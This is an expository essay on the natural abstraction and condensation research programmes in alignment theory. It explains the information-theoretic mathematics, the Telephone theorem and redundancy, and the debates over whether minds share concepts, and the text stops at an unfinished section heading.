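# Natural abstractions and condensation: looking in the world for the concepts that different minds share

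## The question: when must different minds form the same concepts?

Natural abstractions and condensation are two research programmes in alignment theory, the part of AI research that studies how to make machines pursue what people intend. John Wentworth started the first and now works on it with David Lorell. Sam Eisenstat developed the second. Both treat a concept as a quantity that a mind posits to explain what it observes. Both use probability and information theory to work out the conditions under which two minds that model the same world must posit the same quantities, or at least quantities that translate into one another. Whether the world meets those conditions is a separate, empirical question.

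### Two models of one world

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) pose the problem for two idealised reasoners, Alice and Bob, who each learn a probabilistic model of the same environment. They observe the same things, X, and agree on how to divide X into pieces X1, ..., Xn, such as separate places or moments. They have learned enough that their models give the same probability to every possible set of observations, so nothing they could see in X would favour one model over the other. The models may still differ internally. Each contains latent variables, which are unobserved quantities posited to explain the observations, such as the bias of a die behind a series of rolls or a tree behind a pattern of light on the eye. Alice's latent variables together make up her ontology, the set of concepts in which she describes the world, and Bob's make up his. The problem is to determine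 when Alice can be certain that her concepts can be expressed in terms of Bob's, whatever his are.

The set-up rests on two further assumptions. First, the latent variables must account for every connection between the pieces, so that someone who knew the values of those variables could learn nothing more about one piece from another. Second, the two reasoners must divide X into the same pieces, though they may disagree about parts of the world outside X. This second assumption is substantial because, as the alignment researcher Abram Demski points out in *Condensation* (2025), his explanation of Eisenstat's theory, dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them.

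The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that two theories can make exactly the same predictions and have radically different internal structures. If nothing else constrained a mind's concepts, translation between minds would be a matter of luck. But people do understand each other, and in a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth uses a child's first words to show how surprising that is. A baby learns what "apple" means from one or two examples. There are so many ways to sort all possible one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that finding the right one by brute force would take something like two to the power of a million labelled examples. The baby must therefore already have most of the candidate concepts before it hears the word.

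That argument shows that babies start with strong expectations about which things deserve a name, but not where those expectations come from. Babies share a biology as well as a world, so they could all be dividing up the world in the same peculiar way. Wentworth and Lorell add nonhuman evidence: artificial neural networks seem to contain representations of concepts that people recognise, and researchers can often merge or graft separately trained networks. This helps, though many of those networks learned from text and pictures that people made. A theory could explain why different minds agree and give some idea of where the agreement would stop.

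The same question comes up in science, even without a second mind to compare. A physicist who works with Newton's concept of gravity would like to know in advance that some later theory will have a place for it, as general relativity did. A psychologist who explains test scores by a few underlying factors would like to justify those factors by more than their fit to the data.

### Why alignment researchers care

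People have goals about things they do not directly observe. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes the central difficulty of alignment as the fact that human values are a function of the latent variables in human models of the world. Someone who wants a stranger to be happy wants the stranger to actually be happy, not just to see a convincing picture of a smiling stranger or to believe that the stranger is happy. But "happy" and "stranger" are variables in that person's model, so a machine acting on the wish needs something in its own model, or in the world, for those variables to refer to.

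Wentworth shows what goes wrong without it. Suppose a machine tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In some of these worlds, a massacre is under way in a country that the news rarely covers. The person marks a world down if they see a picture of mass graves but otherwise doesn't notice the massacre, so the machine learns that massacres are bad when they reach the newspapers. Asking the person to rank the machine's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they may be unable to foresee an action's consequences or may lack the concepts to describe it. A premodern thinker asked to approve a genetic engineering project, for example, would have had no concept to connect it to. Watching what people do doesn't solve the problem either, because behaviour depends on people's estimates and doesn't reveal how much they care about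 things that their choices never affect.

If the machine's designers have it adopt the human model of the world, it inherits that model's errors and predicts badly. If they let it keep its own, better model, that model may not contain the variables in which the human goal is written. Wentworth grants that some of these variables correspond to nothing in the world, since a person may sincerely value the happiness of ghosts. He argues that "tree" is different because the pattern recurs all over the Earth and examining one tree yields information about others, which even an alien with a very different model could discover. His problem is to distinguish variables like "tree" from variables like "ghost", and to say exactly what the ones like "tree" correspond to.

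A theory of shared concepts would also narrow the search for human goals. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth points out that he cares about trousers, windows and trees, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. A learner with a list of the high-level variables that people might care about could ignore nearly all the value functions definable over the physical state of the world.

### The tools

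One example introduces most of the mathematics. A bag holds two coins. The first lands heads nine times in ten, and the second lands heads one time in ten. Someone draws a coin at random and tosses it twice without revealing which coin it is.

A random variable is a quantity that takes each of its possible values with some probability. The first toss, X1, is a random variable that comes up heads with probability 1/2, because either coin may have come out of the bag. The identity of the coin, Λ, is also a random variable, and it is called latent because nobody sees it.

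Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Demski explains why it is a logarithm by comparing two notebooks with one. Two notebooks hold twice as much information, but the number of states they can be in together is the product of their separate numbers, so a measure that adds across notebooks has to be the logarithm of the number of states. A choice among 26 equally likely letters carries log2 26, or about 4.7 bits. When the probabilities p are unequal, the entropy H(X) is the average of log2(1/p). Claude Shannon proved that no code can record the value of X in fewer bits than this on average. Demski gives the example of a diary of birds at a feeder, in which the most common visitor gets the shortest entry. If four species account for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the visits, the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 use an average of 1.75 bits per visit, which equals the entropy. A fixed-length code would use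 2 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average number of bits that someone who knows Y still needs to record X. The first toss has an entropy of 1 bit, but for someone who knows the coin, H(X1|Λ) is 0.47 bits. A conditional entropy of zero means that Y determines X completely. The theorems on shared concepts use this fact throughout, establishing that one person's concept is a function of another's by showing that a conditional entropy is zero, or small.

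Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Knowing the coin reduces uncertainty about the first toss by 0.53 bits. Knowing the first toss reduces uncertainty about the second by 0.32 bits, since the two agree 82 per cent of the time.

That last saving disappears for someone who knows which coin is being tossed, because the coin explains the whole connection between the tosses. This is called conditional independence. For someone who doesn't know the coin, the probability of two heads is 0.41, well above the 0.25 that unconnected tosses would give. For someone who knows it is the first coin, the probability is 0.81, exactly 0.9 × 0.9, and the second toss gives no further information about the first.

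A Bayes net is a diagram of such facts. Each variable is a node, with arrows running into it from the variables its probabilities depend on. Here arrows run from Λ to X1 and X2, and the diagram stands for the equation P(Λ, X1, X2) = P(Λ) P(X1|Λ) P(X2|Λ). For instance, the probability of picking the first coin and then tossing two heads is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. In Wentworth and Lorell's slightly unusual usage, a diagram asserts only that its equation holds, so some of its arrows may be superfluous. When the equation holds only roughly, they measure the error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of bits wasted by coding the data as if the equation held exactly. Treating the two tosses as independent would waste 0.32 bits, which is again their mutual information.

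The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Unlike entropy, which requires a probability distribution, it is defined for a single string. A program of a few dozen characters can print "01" half a million times, but a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a constant that does not grow with the string. Condensation has a version for random variables, which uses entropy, and a version for strings, which uses Kolmogorov complexity.

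### Equal predictions, different concepts

Alice and Bob now watch a device that shows two digits, each 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. Alice explains the display with two independent fair bits, A and B, where A determines the first digit and B the second. Bob also uses two independent fair bits, A and C, where C = A xor B is 0 when the digits match and 1 when they differ. In his model, A determines the first digit, and the second is A xor C.

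| Display | Probability | Alice's latents (A, B) | Bob's latents (A, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 1/4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 1 | 1/4 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 0 | 1/4 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1 1 | 1/4 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two models give the same probabilities to everything the device can show. The ontologies also translate perfectly as wholes, since either pair of bits determines the other, but they don't translate one concept at a time. Alice's B has zero mutual information with Bob's C and with A, so an investigator who examined Bob's variables one at a time would find no trace of B. If Alice asked Bob to make B equal to 1, he would have to interpret this as a request to make A and C differ.

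Nothing in the display favours Alice's concepts over Bob's. But suppose the device had ten more windows, each showing a copy of the second digit. Bob could still predict all of them, but he would need both of his variables for each one, while Alice would need only one of hers. Her B would now correspond to something that many parts of the world have in common. Alice and Bob would still predict equally well, so any reason for preferring her concepts has to come from something other than predictive accuracy. Wentworth and Lorell propose looking at how many separate parts of the world carry a piece of information, while Eisenstat proposes counting how much of a model one must read to answer a question.

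A translation can also fail outright. In the coin example, suppose Alice's latent variable is the coin and Bob's is just a copy of the first toss. The set-up allows Bob's choice because, once the first toss is known, the second reveals nothing more about it, so the copy accounts for the connection between the tosses. But Alice cannot recover her variable from his. A first head puts the probability of the first coin at 0.9, and a second head raises it to 0.99, so the observations X contain information about her variable that his lacks. The exact requirement for translation is that they contain no such information: I(Λ_A; X | Λ_B) = 0, where Λ_A is Alice's latent variable and Λ_B is Bob's. Anyone who knows Λ_B can then produce Λ_A from it, with some random noise if needed, without looking at X again.

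More data can bring such a case close to the requirement. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Alice and Bob each toss the same coin 1,000 times, and its bias is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each of them records the median result, which is in effect whether heads or tails came up more often. Someone who has seen all of Bob's tosses has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about what Alice recorded. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins so close to fair that either side could easily come up more often, and these make up about 6 per cent of the range. Most real-world concepts will also meet the requirement only approximately, which is why both programmes put so much effort into theorems that tolerate small errors.

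### A short history

Wentworth came to the subject from biology and finance. He told AXRP that biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and pursuing sugar, but their equations for it contain no goals and no model of the world. Economists, he said, talk about markets in much the same way. He wanted a way to get from the low-level description to the high-level one, and came to think that he first needed a theory of abstraction. His essay on what abstraction is dates from June 2020, according to *Natural Abstraction*, an index page on LessWrong, the web forum where most of this work has appeared. The same page dates the start of his project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same concepts, to April 2021. The mathematics of natural latents, the variables for which he and Lorell can guarantee translation,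 followed in December 2023. Their paper on Alice and Bob is dated March 2025 and appeared on the forum that September.

Eisenstat presented his own theory, condensation, at the ODYSSEY conference in 2025. Condensation is a way of organizing information so that one can answer any question by reading little more than the question requires. It resembles Wentworth's work, but Demski reports that Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective and too quick to assume a single correct way of representing things. Eisenstat would rather describe what agents have in common. Demski adds that the mathematics of condensation doesn't support this preference, because it also identifies a correct set of latent variables under its conditions.

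In January 2026 Demski contrasted condensation with ordinary data compression in *Condensation & Relevance*. The difference is that a condensed description lets one answer typical questions from a small part of it. In March Jeremy Gillen and Daniel Chiang compared condensation and natural latents mathematically, and in April Jan Kirchner published an introduction for newcomers, *Elementary Condensation*. Eisenstat has since begun to set out open problems in *Research directions in condensation* (2026). He wants conditions loose enough that interesting data satisfy them and strict enough that any two models that meet them must nearly agree, and he says that his worked examples are still rather artificial. Few people are available to find better ones. The *Natural abstractions* entry in Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the whole field has between one and ten full-time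 researchers.

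## Why the structure is to be sought in the world

Alice's concept B had an advantage over Bob's C only once the device had ten extra windows that copied the second digit. Adding the windows changed the device but not the two reasoners or the mathematics. Wentworth thinks the physical world is like the device with the extra windows, in that a small amount of information about each thing turns up in many other places, and minds that look in those places arrive at the same concepts. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis.

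### Three claims

Wentworth opened his project in 2021 with the essay *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains everything about it that matters far away. The second, human-compatibility, is that people use these summaries as their everyday concepts. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds and learning machines come to use roughly the same summaries.

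"Far away" can mean distant in space, later in time or many causal steps removed. A resistor, for example, affects the rest of its circuit through the relation between voltage and current, V = IR. Given that relation, the motions of the resistor's molecules provide no further information about molecules in a distant component, because noise in between wipes out the rest. Wentworth told AXRP that six numbers specify the position of a water bottle, with perhaps six more for its lid, although the bottle contains something like a mole of particles (6 × 10^23).

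Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. Abstractability depends on physics, which determines how much information about a resistor reaches the other end of a circuit. Human-compatibility depends on what people mean by words such as "bottle". He proposes testing both claims by simulating a realistic system in detail and computing which information survives at a distance. One can then check whether that information fits in a small summary, and whether a person would recognise what the summary describes.

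Convergence is a more mathematical question, because one can start from a description of a learner and its environment and hope to prove that learners of that kind always find certain summaries. But Wentworth said in 2021 that he didn't know exactly what the theorems should be. He planned to train various learners in simulated worlds with known abstractions, look for those abstractions inside the learners, and use the results to work out what to prove.

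Good performance doesn't guarantee that minds converge on the same concepts. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes a system that encrypts everything on the way in and decrypts it on the way out. It can behave perfectly while its internals look like noise. Some other pressure must push minds towards shared concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell suggest two. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel is pushed to keep only the smallest variable that connects its observations, and one that can't depend on any single input is pushed to track what many inputs agree on. Wentworth and Lorell expect both pressures to favour natural latents, the variables for which translation between minds is certain, but this is an intuition they have not yet proved. When AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked which agents the hypothesis covers, Wentworth replied that his mathematics did not yet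 address the question.

Any one of the claims could be true without the others. For example, the world might have small summaries that people mostly ignore, or machines trained on human writing might share people's concepts regardless of the physics.

### From "if" to "whether"

The theorems of both programmes show that if a latent variable meets certain conditions, minds that make the same predictions must agree on it, at least up to translation. A natural latent must explain every connection between the pieces of the world in question (mediation), and an observer must be able to recover it from any one of several pieces (redundancy). Wentworth and Lorell prove that these two conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee this agreement. Their proof holds in any universe to which probability theory applies, but it doesn't establish that anything in a given universe meets the conditions.

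It is easy to describe a universe with no natural latent. Suppose someone again draws one of the two biased coins from the bag and tosses it twice, and these tosses are all there is to observe. A natural latent would have to explain why the tosses tend to match, and an observer would have to be able to work out its value from either toss alone. Heads-heads and heads-tails have the same first toss, so the latent must have the same value in both. Heads-tails and tails-tails have the same second toss, and tails-tails and tails-heads have the same first toss, so the latent must have the same value in all four outcomes. A latent that never varies can't explain why the tosses match 82 per cent of the time. The coin's identity does explain it, but a single toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which coin it is.

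If the person tosses the coin twenty times, we can treat the first ten tosses as one piece of the world and the last ten as another. Either piece alone leaves only about 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so the coin now comes very close to meeting both conditions. The theorem was also true with fewer tosses, but there was nothing for it to apply to.

Condensation can fail in the same way. A perfect condensation lets someone answer any set of questions by reading exactly as many bits as the answers contain. Suppose the two-digit display has a third window that shows 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they match. No window carries information about any other single window, so no two of them can usefully share a latent, and each needs its own bit. Someone who asks about all three must then read three bits, but the answers contain only two, because any two windows determine the other.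 Demski warns in *Condensation* that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. He traces this to interaction information, a measure of how three variables overlap that can be negative, as it is here.

Proof alone therefore cannot establish that minds in the actual world must share concepts. Someone has to check whether the world contains variables that meet the conditions, and if so, which ones. Wentworth and Lorell advise agents who want to communicate to look for parts of the world over which natural latents exist and to use words for those latents. They add that it is still hard to work out which words refer to which latents.

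Wentworth's slogan for this is "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", which he explains in *The Plan* (2023), a statement of his research strategy. In one of his examples, a manager splits a large project between a team that piles up rocks and a team that tests widgets, assuming that they need to consult each other only about things like office space. A widget tester then decides to have all the rocks removed and to install a resonator that shakes the whole building. The manager approves both decisions because neither affects office space. The manager divided the work without first finding out which parts were actually independent. Wentworth thinks that AI researchers who wrote down concepts for their machines by hand made the same mistake.

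Wentworth gives a similar reply to people who think the world is too intricate for any small set of concepts. Someone who models a neural network as a decision tree will need an enormous tree and may conclude that the network is hopelessly complicated, when the problem is the decision to use a tree. As a student, Wentworth argued to a professor that evolved organisms need not be understandable. He changed his mind after reading a textbook by the systems biologist Uri Alon. Random mutations can easily make any gene-regulating protein control any other, yet the networks found in cells don't look random and contain a lot of structure that people can interpret.

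The biology is better evidence than the diagnosis, because anyone can blame a failure to find simple structure on the researcher's choice of concepts. That explanation is convincing only when someone has then found better concepts.

### A gas in a box

Wentworth's most frequent physical example is a gas in a sealed box, which he works through in his 2025 update to *The Plan*. An observer trying to predict the gas is initially somewhat uncertain about where the molecules are and how fast they are moving. Every collision multiplies that uncertainty. If each collision made an error ten times larger, a measurement accurate to twenty decimal places would be useless after about twenty collisions, and a molecule of ordinary air collides billions of times a second. But collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the size of the box. After a short time, the observer can use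 only those quantities to predict anything about the gas.

School physics uses these same quantities in another form. In an ideal gas, the energy and the number of molecules fix the temperature. Pressure then follows from the gas law, pV = NkT, where p is pressure, V volume, N the number of molecules, T temperature and k a constant. Someone outside the box therefore does not need a description of the individual molecules.

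Little of this depends on the observer. Wentworth calls the approach "territory-first" because it derives the concept from the physical system, and he argues that the same few numbers would work for a human, an alien or a superintelligence. In *The Plan* he quotes another researcher who distinguishes superintelligence from omniscience. Only a being with near-perfect knowledge of the starting conditions, and enough computing power to simulate every collision, could do better than the summary. Any other mind has to use the same statistical distribution.

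The result depends on how the molecules interact. If they passed through one another and bounced only off smooth, flat walls, each would keep its speed forever, and an observer could still use measurements of those speeds years later. An error in a measured velocity would make the error in the predicted position grow steadily rather than exponentially. The smallest adequate summary of such a gas would need at least one number for every molecule. A universe where all matter behaves like this is logically possible.

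The gas may not be typical, but Wentworth also has broader evidence from the success of science. Billions of things could affect the speed of a sled on a slope, from the weather to the phase of the moon, but experimenters get consistent speeds by controlling about a dozen. In slides for a talk on the hypothesis, Wentworth adds that something like this must be true "pretty often" for science to work as it does. The argument is reasonable, but it draws on the problems that scientists have managed to solve.

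A reader of the 2025 update suggests that textbooks also contain so many simple diagrams because people can't follow complicated ones. Nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C. A computer simulation of the molecules gives the answer, but a diagram of the reasons would have too many arrows to follow, so nobody draws it. The example is a weak objection to abstractability, because the freezing point is an excellent one-number summary of how methanol behaves. But it does suggest that a simple summary can exist without a simple explanation of where it comes from. Wentworth acknowledges a related gap in his theory, which may identify the variables that belong in a high-level law but leaves the law itself mostly undetermined. For example, it might pick out energy and volume without yielding pV = NkT.

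### In how many universes?

Other researchers hope for a theory that depends less on such facts. Agent foundations, the branch of alignment research that looks for a general account of what an agent is, often takes the theory of computation as its model. *Agent foundations*, an essay on the field's methods, argues that once people had a good definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without checking it against reality again, because computation is the same whatever the computer is made of. The essay concedes that Archimedes could hardly have discovered the theory by thought alone. He knew human beings, who are examples of general-purpose computers, but nothing in his experience suggested the idea of a computing machine.

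*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026), a LessWrong post, offers a useful test for deciding which kind of theory alignment needs. The test is to ask how different a universe could be from ours before a given alignment strategy stopped working there. For instance, would the strategy still work if the physics were different but the mathematics were the same? The argument is still a sketch, as the author marks the post as incoherent and under major revision, and has moved the discussion of levels of abstraction to a separate post.

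Its model is Kant's attack on proofs of God's existence. As the author reads him, Kant listed the levels at which one can define God, from pure logic down to the apparent order of this universe, and argued that none of these definitions has enough content to support a proof. The author wants to do the same for agency, either to refute agent foundations on principle or to find untried directions.

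Computation, for comparison, can be described at several levels. The most abstract defines it by what an idealised machine could ever produce, which is enough to prove that two very different formalisms, Turing machines and the lambda calculus, compute the same things. A more detailed level sorts problems by how quickly the work of solving them grows with their size. People often treat a problem as practical to solve only if that work grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, but this is already a claim about our universe, and we can conceive of others where it is false. A still more detailed level describes the chips and neurons that do the computing.

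The natural abstraction programme's claims differ in how much they assume about the universe. The theorem about translating natural latents holds wherever probability theory does. Wentworth's theorem about information that survives over long distances requires that things act directly only on their neighbours, as they do in our universe because nothing travels faster than light. The gas summary also requires collisions that amplify errors but leave some quantities unchanged. The concept of a tree requires trees, so an alignment strategy that relied on a machine's having that concept would work in very few universes. The strategy only has to work in ours, but its designers must know that the facts it depends on hold here and will continue to hold.

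The physical facts on which Wentworth's argument depends may not hold in the future. One reader of *Condensation* argues that almost everything of value will eventually consist of abstract computation, so lessons from physical systems may apply only to the present phase of human history. Another replies that the same problems would return inside the computation, which might well resemble the physical world. The reply has some force, but whoever designs a simulated world can choose whether it has local interactions or conserved energy, and Wentworth's argument relies on both.

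Agency may be one of the more general concepts. Wentworth told AXRP that he counts agency and information as mathematical abstractions, for which a theory of abstraction plus further mathematics should be enough. Physical abstractions, such as "water bottle" and "sunglasses", may also require a lot of data about our world. He still studies real agents because he thinks people discover mathematical concepts by starting from intuitions about actual things.

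Wentworth's example is the stock market. According to a well-known family of theorems, anything that nobody can exploit through a series of trades must behave as if it were maximising a single measure of value. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, but even an ideal market need not have such a measure. The rate at which it will exchange Apple shares for Google shares depends on which traders became rich along the way, whereas the theorems tacitly assume that history makes no difference. Wentworth learned this from a result in economic theory, without measuring any market. He and *Agent foundations* agree that experience has to suggest the right concept, but they differ over how long one must keep checking it against the world afterwards.

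### Two senses of "empirical"

When Wentworth announced his project, the natural abstraction hypothesis was empirical in that facts about the world would decide whether it was true, but nobody had tested it. He wrote that researchers lacked even the tools for a test. Computing by brute force what information from a detailed simulation is available at a distance would mean averaging over every source of noise in it, which is impractical for any realistic system.

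He therefore set out to build an instrument, a "thermometer for abstractions", that would find the abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form. The ultimate test would be whether it returned concepts that people recognise when applied to the real world. One reader complained that the announcement didn't explain what would count as success or failure. The complaint is fair, because the hypothesis refers to "most physical systems" and "a wide variety" of minds without giving a threshold at which it would be false.

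The 2025 update describes a less direct kind of evidence, in which Wentworth and Lorell check whether their mathematics fits ordinary physical systems such as gases and circuits. This can expose a bad definition, but physicists already understand these systems well, so a good fit is less impressive than a successful prediction about something unfamiliar. The update also describes a "mind-first" approach of training different neural networks on data from the physical world and looking for what they represent in common. Wentworth considers this approach much less developed.

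Some readers think even the study of physical systems has moved too quickly. One compares it to the way Aristotle's followers leapt from a few examples to a general theory, a habit Francis Bacon criticised. This reader would begin with particular words, and suspects that natural latents lump together things as different as an individual rigid object and the class of all trees. Another reader thinks asking for the formula for good concepts is like asking for the formula for a strong economy. Both doubt that concepts have enough in common for one theory to cover them, and only many more worked cases could settle that question.

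### Does the world pick the concepts, or do the agents?

Wentworth's account of the gas is objective in a strong sense, because the collisions determine the right summary and any mind that fails to find it predicts badly. The view that Demski attributes to Eisenstat is intersubjective, since it describes what agents have in common without assuming that a correct description underlies their agreement.

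The two views are harder to separate in practice than this suggests. Even a concept that looks purely intersubjective, such as money, can help an outside observer predict the world. A banknote has value only because people treat it as valuable, but an alien would still need a concept very like money to predict wages, prices and burglaries on Earth. For the alien, people and their shared habits are facts about the world, and their agreement about money has observable effects throughout it.

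Demski notes that the mathematics of condensation is closer to the objective view. Its conditions fix the correct latents up to isomorphism (roughly, a relabelling of their values). Whether a body of data condenses well depends on the data, so agents could not make the three-window display condense perfectly by agreeing with each other.

In both theories, the agent can still influence the starting point. Condensation takes a list of given variables, which Demski recommends reading as the questions that someone wants to answer. They may even be concepts that the person already has. Natural latents likewise presuppose a division of the world into pieces. Once someone has fixed the questions or the pieces, the facts determine which latents qualify, but neither theory derives this starting point from the facts. A botanist and a carpenter with different questions about the same tree could each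 condense their answers well. Eisenstat's theorem would not guarantee that their concepts match, because it compares condensations of the same given variables.

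## Proofs about information that survives over distance

A gas in a sealed box keeps its energy, but nearly everything else an observer knew about it soon becomes useless. Wentworth's Telephone theorem extends this idea to any influence that passes through a long series of stages. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023), he wrote that the Telephone theorem had been his main foundation for the mathematics of natural abstraction for about a year and a half.

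### The Telephone theorem

The name comes from the party game in which players whisper a message down a line. The final message usually bears little resemblance to the original, though the last player may still be able to guess how long the original was. Wentworth thinks of physical influence in the same way. A toaster warms a thermometer across the room only through many layers of air, each of which directly affects only the layers next to it.

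In the mathematical version, the message is a random variable X0 and the later stages are X1, X2 and so on. Each stage depends only on the one before, which makes the sequence a Markov chain. The mutual information I(X0;Xn) measures how much someone at stage n can still learn about the original message.

Suppose the message is two fair bits. Every player copies the first bit exactly but flips the second with probability 0.1. After n steps, the second bit is wrong with probability (1 − 0.8^n)/2, which approaches 1/2, the error rate of a random guess. The table shows how much information about the message remains, both for these players and for a second line of more careful players who flip the second bit with probability 0.001.

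| Steps | Bits remaining, flip probability 0.1 | Bits remaining, flip probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 1.08 | 1.95 |
| 10 | 1.01 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

Both columns fall towards 1 bit, which is the information in the part of the message that every player copies exactly. That bit is the abstraction, because it is all that a player far enough down the line can know about the message.

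The general proof starts from the fact that no stage can contain information about the original message X0 that the previous stage lacked. I(X0;Xn) therefore never rises, and since it can't drop below zero, it must level off. The loss at each step equals I(X0;Xn|Xn+1), the information about X0 that Xn would add for someone who already knew Xn+1. As I(X0;Xn) levels off, this loss approaches zero, so observers at neighbouring stages end up drawing almost the same conclusions about X0.

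Those conclusions are the conserved quantity. Let fn(Xn) be P(X0|Xn), the probabilities that an observer at stage n assigns to each possible original message. This function keeps all the information in Xn about X0 and discards the rest. In the limit, fn(Xn) = fn+1(Xn+1). A late observer of the two-bit message is certain of the first bit and gives even odds on the second, so fn depends only on the first bit.

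In *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, Leon Lang gives an exact statement for variables with finitely many values. He proves that a step loses no information about X0 if and only if each of the two stages, taken alone, determines a quantity that captures everything that stage contains about X0, and the two quantities are equal with probability 1.

In other cases the equality holds only in the limit. Wentworth imagines someone who cuts two pieces of string to match an original, throws the original away, cuts two more to match each piece, and so on. Each cut has an independent random error with standard deviation σ, so no string exactly matches the one it copies. But the average length in each generation preserves information about the original length. In the first generation, the average differs from the original by an error with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ. This figure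 rises towards σ over the generations but never exceeds it, because the errors of later generations mostly cancel out. The average therefore changes less and less from one generation to the next. Lawrence Chan, Lang and Erik Jenner warn in *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to their March 2023 review of Wentworth's work, that many readers miss that two successive quantities may have no chance of being exactly equal at any stage.

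### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is useful for deciding where to look, even though one reader's deliberately uncharitable summary reduced it to a tautology and the observation that nobody can keep losing information forever. A researcher can search neighbouring layers for quantities they share, which Wentworth considers much more tractable than a brute-force calculation over the whole system.

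But the theorem doesn't limit how large those shared quantities can be. Suppose each player receives a digit from 0 to 9, adds 1, and passes on the last digit of the result. Anyone who knows their place in the line can recover the original by counting back, so all 3.3 bits survive and the "summary" is the whole message. The same is true whenever every step is deterministic and reversible. Wentworth had cited the theorem to show that distant parts of a system interact only through a "relatively low-dimensional summary". Chan, Lang and Jenner reply in *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* that this is false, because the theorem also applies to chains in which everything survives.

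Newton's laws are deterministic and reversible, so a chain of exact snapshots of a Newtonian gas conserves all the information about where every molecule started and how fast it was moving. For only the energy, molecule count and volume to survive, some uncertainty has to enter along the way. Wentworth relies on quantum uncertainty, which collisions quickly amplify. This is a reasonable premise about our universe, but it comes from physics rather than from the theorem.

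The theorem doesn't give a rate of decay either. With the more careful players, nearly two bits remain after ten steps, so the second bit is still useful at that distance, although it is worthless in the limit. Chan, Lang and Jenner expect the interesting abstractions to lie at finite distances, perhaps on plateaus where the remaining information hardly changes over many steps.

They also sketch a finite result that doesn't need a chain, which Wentworth had described to them. Suppose there are 1,000 variables and a target Y with an entropy of 10 bits, and the variables are removed one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. These losses add up to at most 10 bits, so at least one removal must lose 0.01 bits or less. Just before that removal, removing any one of the remaining variables would have lost no more than this, so whatever information they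 contain about Y must be almost completely redundant. But they may contain none, because if one variable is a copy of Y and the others are irrelevant, the first removal loses all the information about Y.

Another problem is that the function fn(Xn) summarises what Xn reveals about X0, but an observer may want to predict many distant things. The chain of air between a toaster and a thermometer is different from the chain between the toaster and a smoke alarm, and the theorem allows a different summary for each.

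### Information that many places share

Wentworth wanted a single summary that would work for every direction and every distant target. One of his first examples in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* is a gear spinning in a gearbox. Any small patch of the gear's metal is enough to estimate its rotation speed, so someone who lost the measurements from one patch could recover the speed from the others, but not how a particular atom in that patch was vibrating.

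He defines this using resampling. The procedure starts with the measured values of many variables. It replaces one variable's value with a new one drawn at random, using the probabilities implied by all the others, then repeats this for another variable, and so on. The redundant information is the information that the final values still contain about the original ones, I(X^0;X^∞), where X^0 is the full set of starting values and X^∞ is the set after arbitrarily many draws. The redundant information hypothesis is that every natural abstraction is a function of this information.

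The smallest example is a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, each determines the other, so the result survives forever. If the record is wrong one time in ten, every draw has a 10 per cent chance of changing the value, and the result is gradually lost, like the second bit of the two-bit message.

To connect redundancy with distance, Wentworth pictures a system as a series of nested layers, like the layers of metal around a point in the gear. The Telephone theorem implies that information that travels through many layers must be recoverable from each layer separately. If someone resamples a variable in one layer, the other layers still hold that information, so the new value must agree with it. Anything that travels far therefore survives resampling, and given everything that survives, very distant parts of the system are independent. In the gear, once someone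 knows the speed of rotation, knowing how one piece of metal rattles doesn't help them predict how a distant piece rattles. Wentworth also argues that the remaining interactions stay local, so one can study the details of one part of the gear without knowing the details of the whole.

Resampling a finite system for long enough, however, destroys all the information in it, provided that every combination of values is possible. Wentworth shows this with repeated measurements of a stick. Suppose there are 10,000 measurements, each accurate to about a centimetre. Each round of resampling redraws the stick's length from the measurements, then the measurements from the new length, and this shifts their average by something like a tenth of a millimetre. The average drifts by about a millimetre after a hundred rounds and by more than ten centimetres after a million, by which point the original length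 is lost. More measurements would slow the drift, and infinitely many would stop it. Whether the length survives therefore depends on which goes to infinity first, the number of measurements or the number of rounds. Wentworth said he was aiming for a physicist's level of rigour and hoped a mathematician would clean this up.

Chan, Lang and Jenner add a problem case in which every variable has exactly one perfect copy, so all the information in the system survives, however trivial. Redrawing several variables at once would remove information that only two variables share, but then someone has to decide how many to redraw. Numbers pose a different problem. One reader observed, of a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water on the floor, that nobody could recover the concept "three" from any one of them.

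Wentworth still concluded that abstractability was "now basically proven" for worlds with local laws like ours, though he acknowledged in the same passage that he had not yet dealt with the dimension of the summary. This is a large omission because abstractability is the claim that the summary is small.

### What a small summary would imply

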